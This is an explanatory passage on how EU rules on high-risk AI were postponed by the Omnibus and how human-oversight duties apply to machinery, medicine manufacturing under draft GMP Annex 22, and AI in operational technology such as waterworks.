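The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review, the rules for Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure and employment, move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

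### A separate route for machinery

Besides changing the date for machinery, the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the move was meant to avoid overlapping rules. Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to products in Section B, and Articles 14 and 26 aren't among them. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation.

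A memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website states that these requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as human oversight, data and risk management, and must apply from 2 August 2028. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* adds that, in principle, manufacturers won't need separate assessments under the two laws. The change concerns AI that affects a machine's safety. Eurogip's examples are anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people.

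The change could leave a gap. The memorandum's list of articles that the new requirements must reflect omits Article 26, which requires the plant to provide a trained overseer with authority and support. Manufacturers will have to build machines that people can oversee, but the plant's duty apparently doesn't carry over, so general workplace safety law would have to cover it.

The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, replaces the older Machinery Directive from January 2027. It has a rule on supervising autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse trucks. Where supervision is relevant, the supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely, stop and restart it, or move it to a safe position. Under the rule, the plant decides how many trucks one person can supervise. Someone who watches 20 trucks and needs a minute to handle each alert can't respond promptly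 to all of them if three stop together.

### Medicines and operational technology

Medicine manufacturers may face stricter rules on AI than other manufacturers. In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft Annex 22 to its guide on good manufacturing practice, and the final text may differ. For applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes language models from these applications. In less critical applications, qualified staff have to make sure that a language model's output is suitable.

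The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A manufacturer that wants AI to inspect vials therefore has to know how many defects its human inspectors miss. If the manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person will check the output, it has to keep records of those checks, and the person may have to review every output. The manufacturer still chooses the confidence level below which the model should return "undecided", and has to justify the amount of human review it considers enough.

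Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment such as pumps and valves. In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance advises operators of critical infrastructure to train staff, keep people involved in important decisions and maintain a safe fallback in case the AI fails. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions. A waterworks following this advice might let a language model summarise alarms, but a person or a conventional safety system would decide whether to shut a valve.

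The guidance isn't legally binding, and companies decide for themselves which decisions need a person and how to test that person's performance. Medicine inspectors can ask manufacturers for their records, but nobody automatically checks whether a waterworks has followed the agencies' advice. A regulator, insurer or customer could change that by making the advice a condition of a licence, policy or contract.
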